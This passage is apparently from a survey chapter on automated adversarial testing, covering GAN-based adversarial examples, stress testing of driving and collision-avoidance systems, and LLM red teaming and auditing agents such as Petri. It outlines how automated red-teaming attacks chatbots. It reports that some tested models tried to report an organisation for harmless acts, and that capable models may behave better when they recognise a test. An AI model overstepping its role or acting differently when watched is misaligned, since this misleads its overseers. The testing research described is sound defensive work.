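A generator makes each example from a list of numbers, and these lists form its *latent space*. Nearby lists give similar examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one list to another, their generator produced handwritten digits that changed gradually from one numeral into the next. The latent space is convenient to search because a small change to a list usually gives another plausible picture, whereas randomly changing the pixels of a photograph usually just makes it noisy.

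A search needs an objective that rewards failure and penalises nonsense. Suppose a generator has the task of making stop signs, and the tester wants one that the system under test reads as a speed limit. A simple objective is

$$\min_z \;\underbrace{-\log f(\text{speed limit}\mid G(z))}_{\text{failure}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\bigl(-\log c(\text{stop}\mid G(z))\bigr)}_{\text{realism}}.$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the system under test assigns to the wrong answer, $c$ is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the right one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to realism. The failure term shrinks as the system assigns the wrong answer a higher probability, and the realism term grows as the picture looks less like a stop sign.

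The table shows one step of the search with $\lambda = 1$. All the numbers are invented, and the latent space has only two dimensions, while real ones often have about a hundred.

| Latent list $z$ | System's probability for "speed limit" | Separate classifier's probability for "stop" | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0.2, −0.5) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 2.30 + 0.02 = 2.32 |
| Candidate A: (0.3, −0.5) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.20 + 0.05 = 1.25 |
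| Candidate B: (0.2, −0.4) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12 |

Candidate B already makes the system answer "speed limit", but the search moves to A because the picture from B no longer looks much like a stop sign, so the system may have been right not to call it one. The program then tries neighbours of A and repeats the process until the system gives the wrong answer for a picture that the separate classifier still accepts as a stop sign. If the tester has access to the system's internals, the program can calculate which direction lowers the objective fastest instead of trying neighbours one by one.

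Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used an objective of this form. They added a term that keeps the search close to a random starting point, since otherwise it might find the same picture every time. Most earlier research on *adversarial examples*, inputs built to make a model fail, began with a real picture and changed its pixels slightly. Defences were designed for the same kind of change. Some came with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size could alter the classifier's answer for a given picture. Song and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could manufacture a new stop sign, in another font or a smaller size, that people would still read correctly, instead of putting stickers on an existing one.

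"Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models" attacked two certified classifiers of handwritten digits, using 1,000 generated pictures of each digit for each classifier. Five paid online workers labelled every picture, with the option of saying that it showed no digit. The majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The certificates had guaranteed that pixel changes of up to a tenth of the full range could fool the first classifier on at most 35% of pictures and the second on at most 5.8%. Those proofs were still correct, but they covered only small changes to known pictures, and the attack was not limited to such changes.

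These success rates measure *validity*, which means whether a generated case could occur in the world and has a correct answer. They don't measure how often the classifiers failed, because the search was designed to produce only pictures that the classifiers got wrong. For about one picture in eight, most of the workers didn't see the intended digit either, so the misclassification is little evidence of a fault in the classifier. For the digit 1, fewer than half of the pictures aimed at the first classifier were valid.

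Collecting five votes on each of 10,000 pictures requires 50,000 human judgements per classifier, for one of the easiest tasks in computer vision. *AT-GAN* (2019) makes the related criticism that agreement from a separate classifier does not guarantee that a picture looks realistic to people, so the method needs human judges. Advocates can answer that telling a 3 from an 8 takes no imagination and far less effort than inventing a failure. That is true for digits, but a judge of street scenes has to decide what the car should have done, which may be unclear.

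The method also worked against classifiers trained on pixel-level attacks. Song and colleagues reported success rates of 84% to 91% on handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of faces. Ordinary pixel attacks had success rates of 10% to 60%, though they warned that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Most of the pictures that fooled one digit classifier didn't fool others. Three classifiers without certificates identified more than 92% of them correctly, and the two certified ones identified 77% and 84%. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model, which is tedious work better suited to a machine than to people.

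In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a second network, an inverter, to turn a real input back into a latent list. Their program generated thousands of examples from lists close to that one and gave each one to the system. If none changed the system's answer, the program widened the search a little and tried again. Of the examples that did change the answer, it kept the one closest to the original. The method needs only the system's answers, so it can be used on a commercial product. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) describes a way to search the latent space of a much better image generator when the tester can query the system only a limited number of times.

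Zhao and colleagues tried their method on Google Translate in October 2017. A sentence has no single correct translation, so they counted a failure when the English sentence contained two verbs and the German translation had only one of them. The search found that the German translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" omitted "eating", although the translation of the same sentence about a dim restaurant kept both verbs. This was a failure of a widely used product on an ordinary sentence, and few testers would have guessed that the choice of room mattered. But the researchers had already decided to look for dropped verbs, so the search found an example of a kind of failure they had chosen in advance.

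They also measured how far the search had to move in the latent space before a classifier's answer changed. The average distance was 1.24 for a digit classifier that was right about 90% of the time and 1.61 for one that was right almost 99% of the time. Across 80 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally had greater distances. A tester could therefore compare models without labelled data, which would be useful in a context where nobody has collected any yet.

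The weakness of this measure is that a changed answer may still be correct. One way Zhao and colleagues' search changed a classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" was by turning a tree into a tower. They acknowledge that their method assumes small moves leave the correct answer unchanged, and that larger moves sometimes don't. In a small study with 20 original digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged that 88% of the digits altered to fool the weaker classifier looked handwritten, but only 71% of those altered to fool the stronger one. It seems that the search has to go further from realistic cases to find failures in better systems. Still, the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* lists unnatural inputs among the shortcomings of the early attacks, and people in Zhao and colleagues' study preferred the search's pictures to those of an older pixel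 attack 78% of the time.

### Adding the system's error to the loss

Searching for each failure separately takes time. An alternative is to train the generator so that almost everything it makes is a failure. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, did this with a network they called AdvGAN. Its generator takes a real picture instead of a random list and produces a small change to add to it. The loss has three parts:

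$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the system under test gives the wrong answer the tester chose. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the original adversarial loss, which uses a discriminator to keep the altered picture looking real, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ penalises changes above a set size. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of these terms.

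AdvGAN fooled an undefended classifier of handwritten digits with 98.3% of its pictures. The rate was 91.1% without the GAN part of the loss, so the discriminator seems to have improved the attack as well as the pictures' appearance. Xiao and colleagues also altered 100 photographs and asked online workers whether the original or the altered version of each looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

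AdvGAN is also fast. Once trained, it produced 1,000 pictures in under a hundredth of a second, while a method that optimised each picture individually took more than three hours. At AdvGAN's rate, a million cases would take about ten seconds, excluding the time to train the generator and the time the system under test needs to respond. A digit classifier responds almost instantly, but a driving system may need a minute of simulation per case, in which case the generator's speed hardly matters.

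Training this way seems to require access to the system's internals. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by training a copy of the system on its answers and attacking the copy. When they kept updating the copy with the system's answers to the generator's latest pictures, more than 90% of the resulting attacks on digit classifiers also worked on the original. Without these updates, the rate fell to 31% for one classifier.

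Defences greatly reduced AdvGAN's success. When Xiao and colleagues prepared attacks against an ordinary classifier and tried them on versions trained to resist such attacks, between 6% and 29% succeeded, depending on the classifier and the defence. These rates were usually higher than those of two rival methods, but far below 98%.

For someone looking for unanticipated contexts, the larger problem is that AdvGAN only retouches existing pictures, so a photograph of a quiet street remains a photograph of a quiet street. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes a method that removes this restriction but still uses the system's error in training. It starts with a GAN that already makes whole pictures and continues training it against the system under test. The reported success rate of 80% was roughly the same as Song and colleagues'. But when a developer retrained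 the classifier on the failures that Song and colleagues' search had found, that search soon stopped finding more, because its generator did not change. The new generator could adapt to the retrained classifier and kept finding failures.

An attacker would consider the fixed generator the weaker tool. When a search stops finding failures, the developer learns only that the system can now handle what one generator can produce.

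### Retraining on near failures

The methods described so far need a collection of examples to start. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, started with none. They tested a simulated car with lane-keeping software, and each test was an empty road. A test's score was the largest share of the car's body outside the lane at any moment of the drive, and a score above 0.95 counted as a failure.

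Their program, WOGAN, begins by running the car on 60 random roads. It then trains an auxiliary network to predict a road's score from its shape, which is much quicker than running the simulator. It also trains a GAN on the roads tested so far, choosing the high-scoring ones more often. The GAN generates new roads until one is drivable and predicted to score highly. The program runs the car on that road, records the result and repeats the cycle. Over time it favours high scores more strongly, so it explores at first and later concentrates on roads like those that caused or nearly caused a failure. Peltomäki and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives a score instead of a probability, because it is less prone to producing the same output repeatedly.

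Peltomäki and colleagues show two roads that look much alike and that a human driver would handle equally well, yet the car scored 0.26 on one and 0.99 on the other. A red team would find it hard to tell by eye which of two such roads was dangerous, so this is close to the ideal case for a machine.

The researchers gave WOGAN two hours of computing time and repeated the experiment 20 times. They compared it with random road generation and with Frenetic, a genetic algorithm that mutates roads using rules its designers wrote for the purpose. The table gives averages per run.

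| | Random roads | Frenetic | WOGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 338 | 201 | 254 |
| Failures found | 8.7 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| Share of tests that failed | 2.6% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Diversity of the failing roads | 16.4 | 16.9 | 11.5 |

WOGAN found more than three times as many failures as random testing, with fewer tests. Its lead over Frenetic, the genetic algorithm, is less certain, partly because Frenetic built longer roads that took more time to simulate. WOGAN did worst on the last row, which measures how much the shapes of the failing roads differ from one another. A search that favours what has nearly failed before will tend to produce similar roads. Nobody counted the failure modes, so WOGAN's 31 failures could include fewer of them than Frenetic's 21.

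Peltomäki and colleagues suggest that if such a search finds nothing, this could be a sign that the system has no faults. They say this requires the initial random roads to be representative and the score to behave well, for instance by changing smoothly as the road changes. In their own example, two similar roads have very different scores, so these conditions may be hard to meet.

People also did a good deal of preparation. They described each road by five curvature values, which made about half of all random roads drivable, compared with less than one in 200 for roads drawn through random points on a map. The same description limits what WOGAN can find, because five curvatures cannot represent a fire hose or another car on the road. Within that limit, WOGAN does not depend on historical data, so the usual complaint that a GAN can only repeat its records does not apply to it in the same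 way. Later work cited in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) includes an entry in a 2023 competition for testing tools and a version that generates tests for drones.

### Changing the weather

A GAN can be useful to testers even when it isn't used to search for failures. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used one to turn footage of sunny roads into footage of the same roads in heavy snow or hard rain. Earlier test software imitated rain by drawing lines over a picture, so testers could not tell whether the driving model or the unrealistic picture had caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues trained their network on sunny frames from a public collection of driving footage and on 1,000 frames each of snow and rain from YouTube. They did not need footage of the same road in both kinds of weather, because the network learned what the two kinds of footage had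 in common and how they differed.

They avoided labeling the new pictures by using *metamorphic testing*. The tester doesn't need to know the correct steering angle for a frame, only that it should be about the same in snow as in sunshine, because the road is the same. A large difference between the two angles counts as an inconsistency. The table shows how many frames changed the steering angle by more than 10 or 40 degrees for each of three driving models, all entries in a contest run by the online-teaching company Udacity.

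| Driving model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur both finished above Rwightman in the contest, but Rwightman was the most stable of the three in artificial bad weather. A customer choosing by the contest results would not have picked it. This is good evidence that a GAN can expose differences that a test on historical data misses.

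The counts are less impressive than they look because they come from consecutive frames of two video episodes, so one fault can produce thousands of inconsistencies. Autumn's figure for rain doesn't change between 10 and 40 degrees, which suggests that the model broke down completely on those frames, perhaps for a single reason. An inconsistency also doesn't always mean that the model was wrong in bad weather, because it may have been wrong in the sunshine instead. The researchers themselves thought of snow and rain, conditions that any driver could have suggested, and the GAN let them test these without waiting for the weather.

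GANs seem to have been commonly used to change the style of images, for example from artificial to realistic or from one kind of light or weather to another. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a review of research on autonomous vehicles, cites a survey that describes this as their main use in the field.

### Radar clutter and "black swans"

These experiments are old. Apart from Google Translate, they tested only research classifiers, contest entries and the driver built into a simulator, and current systems are far more capable. The methods may still work, but the success rates are very weak evidence of how often they would find a failure in a 2026 robotaxi.

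In a more recent proposal from military radar, *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems*, Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues suggest using generative AI to find "black swans", rare and damaging events that testers didn't expect. According to a 2025 blog post of the same title summarising the paper, they divide testing into three phases. The first measures how well a system performs in ordinary simulated conditions. The second varies those conditions to cover problems engineers know could occur. In the third, a GAN creates scenarios far from the norm, in the hope of finding failures nobody thought of.

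Their example is an aircraft radar that has to detect moving targets on the ground despite *clutter*, the unwanted echoes from terrain and other surfaces. The team generated 5,000 radar maps with a detailed simulator and tested several learned detectors on them. The best detector located targets very precisely. When they raised the power of the clutter by 6 decibels, roughly a factor of four, performance fell significantly. In response, they increased the simulated antenna from 50 elements to 200.

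In the third phase, a GAN produced a realistic clutter map in less than 4 milliseconds, compared with 900 for the simulator, and its maps included features such as rivers and lakes. A million maps would take the simulator more than ten days and the GAN a little over an hour. This speedup matters for a method that depends on trying very many cases.

But the blog post reports no black swan among the results. The weakness that led to the larger antenna emerged in the second phase, because engineers decided to turn up the clutter. The GAN could imitate clutter, but its use for finding unexpected failures remains a proposal. There is some reason to doubt that use, since the GAN objective rewards maps that resemble the training data, and a discriminator learns to reject scenarios "far from the norm". Engineers would need to add a search like those described above and a way to decide whether a strange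 map could occur in the world. An earlier paper on the same kind of task, *Generative Adversarial Network for Radar Signal Generation* (2020), left open whether a GAN could produce accurate signals of a kind absent from its training data.

In 2025 and 2026, the practical use of GANs in testing is probably closer to what the radar team demonstrated than to what it proposed. Diffusion models and language models have taken over much of the generation of new scenes and text. But a GAN makes each example in a single pass, while a diffusion model usually needs several, so GANs remain attractive as a fast substitute for a slow simulator. The GAN then supplies the cases, and a separate search or an engineer has to decide which to try.

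## The case for other automated adversaries

Many people who want a program to search for failures would not choose a GAN. GANs are hard to train because the two networks have to improve at about the same pace. They also suit pictures better than text, because a generator improves by small steps, and a pixel can be made slightly brighter while a word can only be replaced with another word. Events that unfold over time are also awkward, because a GAN normally finishes its example before the test starts, but what a cyclist must do next to cause trouble depends on how the car reacted a second ago.

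Other generators have also overtaken GANs. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported this in a 2021 paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies and found language models in 33 of them, diffusion models in 28 and GANs in 16. These counts reflect researchers' preferences, which are partly fashion, and don't measure how many failures each kind of model found.

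### The likeliest path to a failure

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) runs the system under test in a simulator that also models its surroundings, and it doesn't need an image generator. At each time step, the simulator would normally pick *disturbances* at random, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's next stride or another pilot's turn, but in AST a learning program chooses them.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

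$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T\in E.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance chosen, $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ measures how likely that disturbance is in that state, and $E$ is the set of failures. The probabilities matter because some failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming driver can swerve into any car at the last moment, and an engineer would learn little about the car from the resulting crash.

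The program searches by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that earn a high score. A run that ends in failure earns a large fixed bonus, while any other run loses points equal to its *miss distance*, a measure of how far it stayed from failure. Each step also adds $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian's ordinary walk has a probability of 0.1 and misses the car by one metre, a stumble into the car's path has a probability of 0.01, and a sprint into its path has a probability of 0.001. With a bonus of 100, the three runs score −3.3, 95.4 and 93.1, so AST returns the stumble.

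Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Starting from 100 realistic two-aircraft encounters, AST found a path to failure in 18. In a separate comparison with limited computing time, AST found more failures when given more time, while random simulation found none.

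Many of the 18 encounters involved odd flying, such as a pilot who manoeuvred against the system's instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues thought that some of these encounters were rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that make real pilots careful. AST searches for the failures that are most likely according to its model of the surroundings, so a mistake in that model changes which failures the search returns.

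With three aircraft, AST found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received an instruction to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and the messages from different pairs had contradicted each other. An engineer examining one aircraft at a time would miss this kind of interaction. AST found this real and important fault without any hint, which is good evidence that the search works. But the ACAS X developers already knew about the fault when Lee and colleagues showed it to them, so it was not an unanticipated failure.

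They also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which one collision-avoidance system failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, stayed safe. With the roles reversed, it found 39. A developer could use this comparison to check whether an update that is safer on average does worse in some situations. The number of paths overstates the variety of failures, though, because ACAS X's 28 came from only ten starting encounters.

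When AST finds no failure, Lee and colleagues can't tell whether none is reachable or the program missed it. The scoring can even steer the search away from failures. The program gets no bonus until it finds a failure, and without a miss distance to guide it, it scores highest until then by choosing ordinary disturbances, which seldom cause one. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) addresses this with an algorithm that had done well on problems where rewards are rare. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the algorithm found failures without the miss distance in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve. The choice of algorithm matters in easier cases too. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the tree search Lee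 and colleagues had used, and found them more efficiently.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

AST finds a path to a failure, but a regulator may also want to know how often a car will crash. To help estimate that rate, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around the car in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Most of the simulated vehicles behave like the human drivers in a large collection of recordings. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

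Training a program to cause crashes in traffic is hard because nearly every moment on the road is harmless, and the program learns nothing about crashes from those moments. Feng and colleagues deleted the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the program learned to cause crashes, while the same program trained on all the data made no progress.

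Rigged traffic exaggerates the danger, so each crash has to count for less than one. The estimate is

$$P(\text{crash})\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{crash in }x_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is everything that happened in test $i$, $P(x_i)$ is how probable it is in natural traffic and $q(x_i)$ how probable it is in the rigged traffic. If a sequence of manoeuvres is 1,000 times as common in the rigged traffic, a crash that it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. In the main simulation, the car crashed in about one rigged test in 310, compared with one natural test in about 6.3 million. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within the margin of error.

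The table gives the number of tests needed to reduce that margin to 30% of the estimated rate. On the two tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
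| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This impressive speed-up is in estimating a crash rate, and it doesn't mean that the tests find 1,000 times as many kinds of failure. They varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving weather and other conditions for later. The weighting also imposes a limit that training can't remove, because if a situation never occurs in the model of natural traffic, $P(x_i)$ is zero and a crash in it adds nothing to the estimate.

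A program that controls the traffic may also cause crashes that no driver could have avoided. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021) calculated the paths open to the car, given its possible steering and acceleration, and counted a scenario as interesting only if at least one path was safe. They also scored each scenario's difficulty, for example by how few safe paths there were and how precisely the car would have had to steer. Their generator made about 240 scenarios an hour with up to 80 crashes, and an ideal car could have avoided over 90% of those crashes by acting about two seconds beforehand. The calculation automates part of the judgement about whether a scenario is valid, which people otherwise have to make. However, the faster version assumes that every other vehicle keeps to a fixed path, whereas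 a real driver might brake on seeing the car swerve.

### Generating scenes

Developers train a *diffusion model* by adding random noise to real examples and having the model remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it in steps until a new example appears, such as a picture or a set of vehicle paths. Training needs no opposing network, so developers don't have to keep two networks in balance as they do with a GAN. A tester can also steer the process without retraining the model, by having a second program adjust the draft after each step towards, say, a smaller gap between two vehicles. Too strong an adjustment gives an impossible scene and too weak an adjustment gives an ordinary one, so the tester has to choose a strength in between, much like choosing $\lambda$ in a search of a GAN's latent space.

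Language models are another source of scenes. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes SCENGE, a system that starts from a plain sentence about a harmless situation, such as a car driving round a corner. A program looks up relevant entries in a small library of traffic rules, driving-test questions and common types of accident. A language model uses these to invent one road user who will endanger the car, then writes the scene as code for a driving simulator. In the second stage, another program adds ten background vehicles and adjusts the paths of the four that matter most. It moves them closer to the car and into its line of sight to the danger, while penalising jerky movements that no real vehicle would make.

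The three driving programs under test collided in an average of 82.0% of SCENGE's scenarios. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 31.96% over existing methods, but this figure is the difference in percentage points between SCENGE and the average of five rival methods. The best of the five, which also uses a language model, reached 75.1%, about seven points below SCENGE.

Those three programs were fairly simple research agents. SCENGE had much less effect on LMDrive, a driving system based on a large vision-language model. LMDrive's driving score fell from 87.7 on routes without hazards to 80.4 (± 5.5) in SCENGE's full scenarios. SCENGE also deliberately closes off the car's escape routes, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. A check like Ghodsi and colleagues' would make the collision rates easier to interpret.

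The scenes do seem plausible. Thirty licensed drivers rated their realism 4.8 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues also re-enacted two of them on a closed road, 15 times each. A real automated vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out of hiding in 11 of 15 runs and failed to change course for a scooter in nine of 15. The developers ran all of these tests themselves and kept the vehicle's appearance confidential. Any driving instructor could have suggested their main example, a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked truck. The program mostly contributed the arrangement of the surrounding vehicles. Adjusting six paths caused fewer collisions than adjusting two, perhaps because the car drove more cautiously when the traffic was visibly chaotic.

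A *world model* is a learned model that replaces the simulator. It predicts what the sensors would record next, given what the car does. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. According to Waymo, most driving companies train their simulation models only on footage from their own cars, whereas Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

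Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road and its users, or sending the car down a different route from the recorded one. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

Waymo claims that the model is highly realistic, can show situations its fleet has never observed, and prepares the cars for rare events. The company expects the model to help its robotaxi service expand, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The videos make it believable that the model can show situations the fleet has never observed. But Waymo published no measurements or outside evaluation with them, so readers cannot tell how closely the simulated lidar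 matches a real sensor or how many faults the simulations have exposed. The rarest scenes are the hardest to check. If the fleet has never encountered an elephant, for example, Waymo has no real lidar recording of one to compare with the simulation.

In Waymo's description, engineers choose the scenes, such as a tornado, so the world model is also not an automated adversary by itself. A search guided by the car's mistakes could presumably choose the scenes instead, but the announcement includes no such search. All the demonstrations also show what a single car meets on the road. A simulator of this kind could have produced a convincing dark junction in 2025 without revealing that hundreds of cars would ask for help at once.

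### Language models as testers

Testers can send a chatbot text and read its replies without a simulator. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an early system that automated this. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. The search space was the set of questions the first model could write, the classifier guided the search, and the result was a list of questions with the answers they provoked. The system found tens of thousands of offensive answers. The researchers also used it to look for other harms, including leaks of private information from the training data.

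The chatbots of 2022 were much weaker than today's, so those numbers are out of date, but one of the difficulties remains. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward questions that produced offensive answers. Their most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but about three-quarters of its questions contained the same word. The program kept repeating what worked, so a large number of failing inputs may have represented very few failure modes.

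Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues addressed this in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) by also rewarding novelty. In simplified form, the score of a test $x$ is

$$R(x)=\text{harm}(x)+\lambda\,\bigl(1-\max_{x'\in H}\text{sim}(x,x')\bigr),$$

where $\text{harm}(x)$ is the classifier's rating of the reply, $H$ is the collection of earlier tests and $\text{sim}$ measures how alike two tests are, from 0 to 1. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5. A test with a harm rating of 0.9 that closely resembles an earlier one, with a similarity of 0.95, scores 0.925. A test with a harm rating of only 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 1.1, so the program learns to move on. With rewards of this kind, Hong and colleagues got toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained extensively to avoid them.

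Choosing $\text{sim}$ is difficult because questions with no words in common can expose the same flaw, and nearly identical questions can expose different ones. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues took another approach in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). Their program keeps a grid with one axis for the type of harm and another for the style of the request, stores the most effective test in each cell, and modifies stored tests to fill or improve other cells. This spreads the search out, but only across categories that somebody has written down, so the grid has no place for a failure outside them.

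### Auditing agents

An *auditing agent* is a language model that conducts a whole investigation instead of writing single questions. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this purpose, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to explore, such as how a model behaves when it discovers wrongdoing at work. An auditor model then invents a setting and holds a long conversation with the model under test, simulating the users and the results of any software tools. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different continuation. Another language model scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

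Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. In one group of tests, the model under test worked for an organisation and came across evidence of misconduct. Some models tried to report the organisation even when the supposed misconduct was plainly harmless, such as discharging clean water into the sea. Anthropic's researchers suspected that these models were following a familiar story more than weighing harm. People had chosen the theme of whistleblowing, but a list of known harms would probably not have included reporting harmless acts. This is better evidence of a search finding an unanticipated failure than most of the driving examples, although a person still had to notice that the result was strange.

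The agents also miss a great deal. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave its investigator agents a model with a planted flaw. A single agent identified the flaw in about 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but the test had a known answer.

Anthropic has since released two further tools. Bloom, from December 2025, generates many situations to measure how often one specified behaviour occurs, so it suits failures that somebody has already identified. Petri 2.0, from January 2026, added more starting instructions and tried to make the invented settings more realistic. Realism matters because a capable model, unlike a car's collision-avoidance software, may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

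### Training the tester and the target together

Developers usually search for failures, repair what they find and then search again. Liu and colleagues did a single round of this with SCENGE. They trained a driving agent on scenarios from some routes and tested it on others, where it collided in 3.1% of cases. An agent trained on the best rival's scenarios collided in 4.3%. Joint training turns such rounds into a continuous contest. A tester $A$ learns to cause failures while the target $T$, the system under test, learns to avoid them:

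$$\min_T\max_A\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\bigl[\text{harm}(x,T(x))\bigr].$$

This objective looks like that of a GAN, but the tester's opponent is the system under test instead of a discriminator, and the aim is a safer system instead of a good generator. The formula doesn't keep the tests realistic, so developers have to add a term that does. They also need to reward useful answers, because otherwise a chatbot can win by refusing every request.

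Suyu Ge and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training the target in *MART* (2023). After four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies to adversarial requests had fallen by up to 84.7%. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu and colleagues had one language model play both parts and learn from each exchange. By their measure, its attacks were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. This benefit is plausible, since the attacker is no longer rewarded for a trick that the target has learned to resist.

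They also proved that the target will respond safely to every input if the contest reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Like the proof for GANs, this one depends on ideal conditions that real training may never reach. The tester may stop finding failures because the target has become robust or because the tester has got stuck, and the score looks the same in both cases. Running a fresh tester against the finished target can help a developer tell which has happened, but this requires the separate search that joint training was meant to replace.

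The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it searches | What guides it | Simulator needed? | Source of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Sequences of disturbances | Failure first, then likelihood | Yes | New combinations of modelled disturbances |
| Trained traffic | Manoeuvres of nearby vehicles | Precision of the estimated crash rate | Yes | Rare manoeuvres made common |
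| Guided diffusion | Pictures or vehicle paths | Realism and a measure of danger | To run driving tests | Variations on the training examples |
| SCENGE | Threats in words, then vehicle paths | Traffic knowledge, closeness and blocked views | Yes | A language model's general knowledge |
| Waymo's world model | Nothing by itself | Engineers' choice of scene | It is the simulator | Videos from outside the fleet |
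| Language-model test writer | Text | Harm classifier and novelty reward | No | Distance from earlier tests |
| Auditing agent | Settings and conversations | Starting instruction and judge model | The auditor acts as one | The auditor's inventions |
| Joint training | The tester's strategies | Failures of a changing target | Depends on the target | Pressure from the target's repairs |

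## The case against relying on either

Critics of red teams and automated adversaries mostly accept that both find real failures. They object to the conclusions that developers, customers and regulators draw when the search ends. Most of these critics write about tests of language models, but much of their criticism also applies to a GAN used to find stop signs that an AI system misreads.

### A clean result

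In December 2024, people from universities, government and industry met at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to discuss AI testing. In its summary of the workshop, CSET (2025) wrote that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does.

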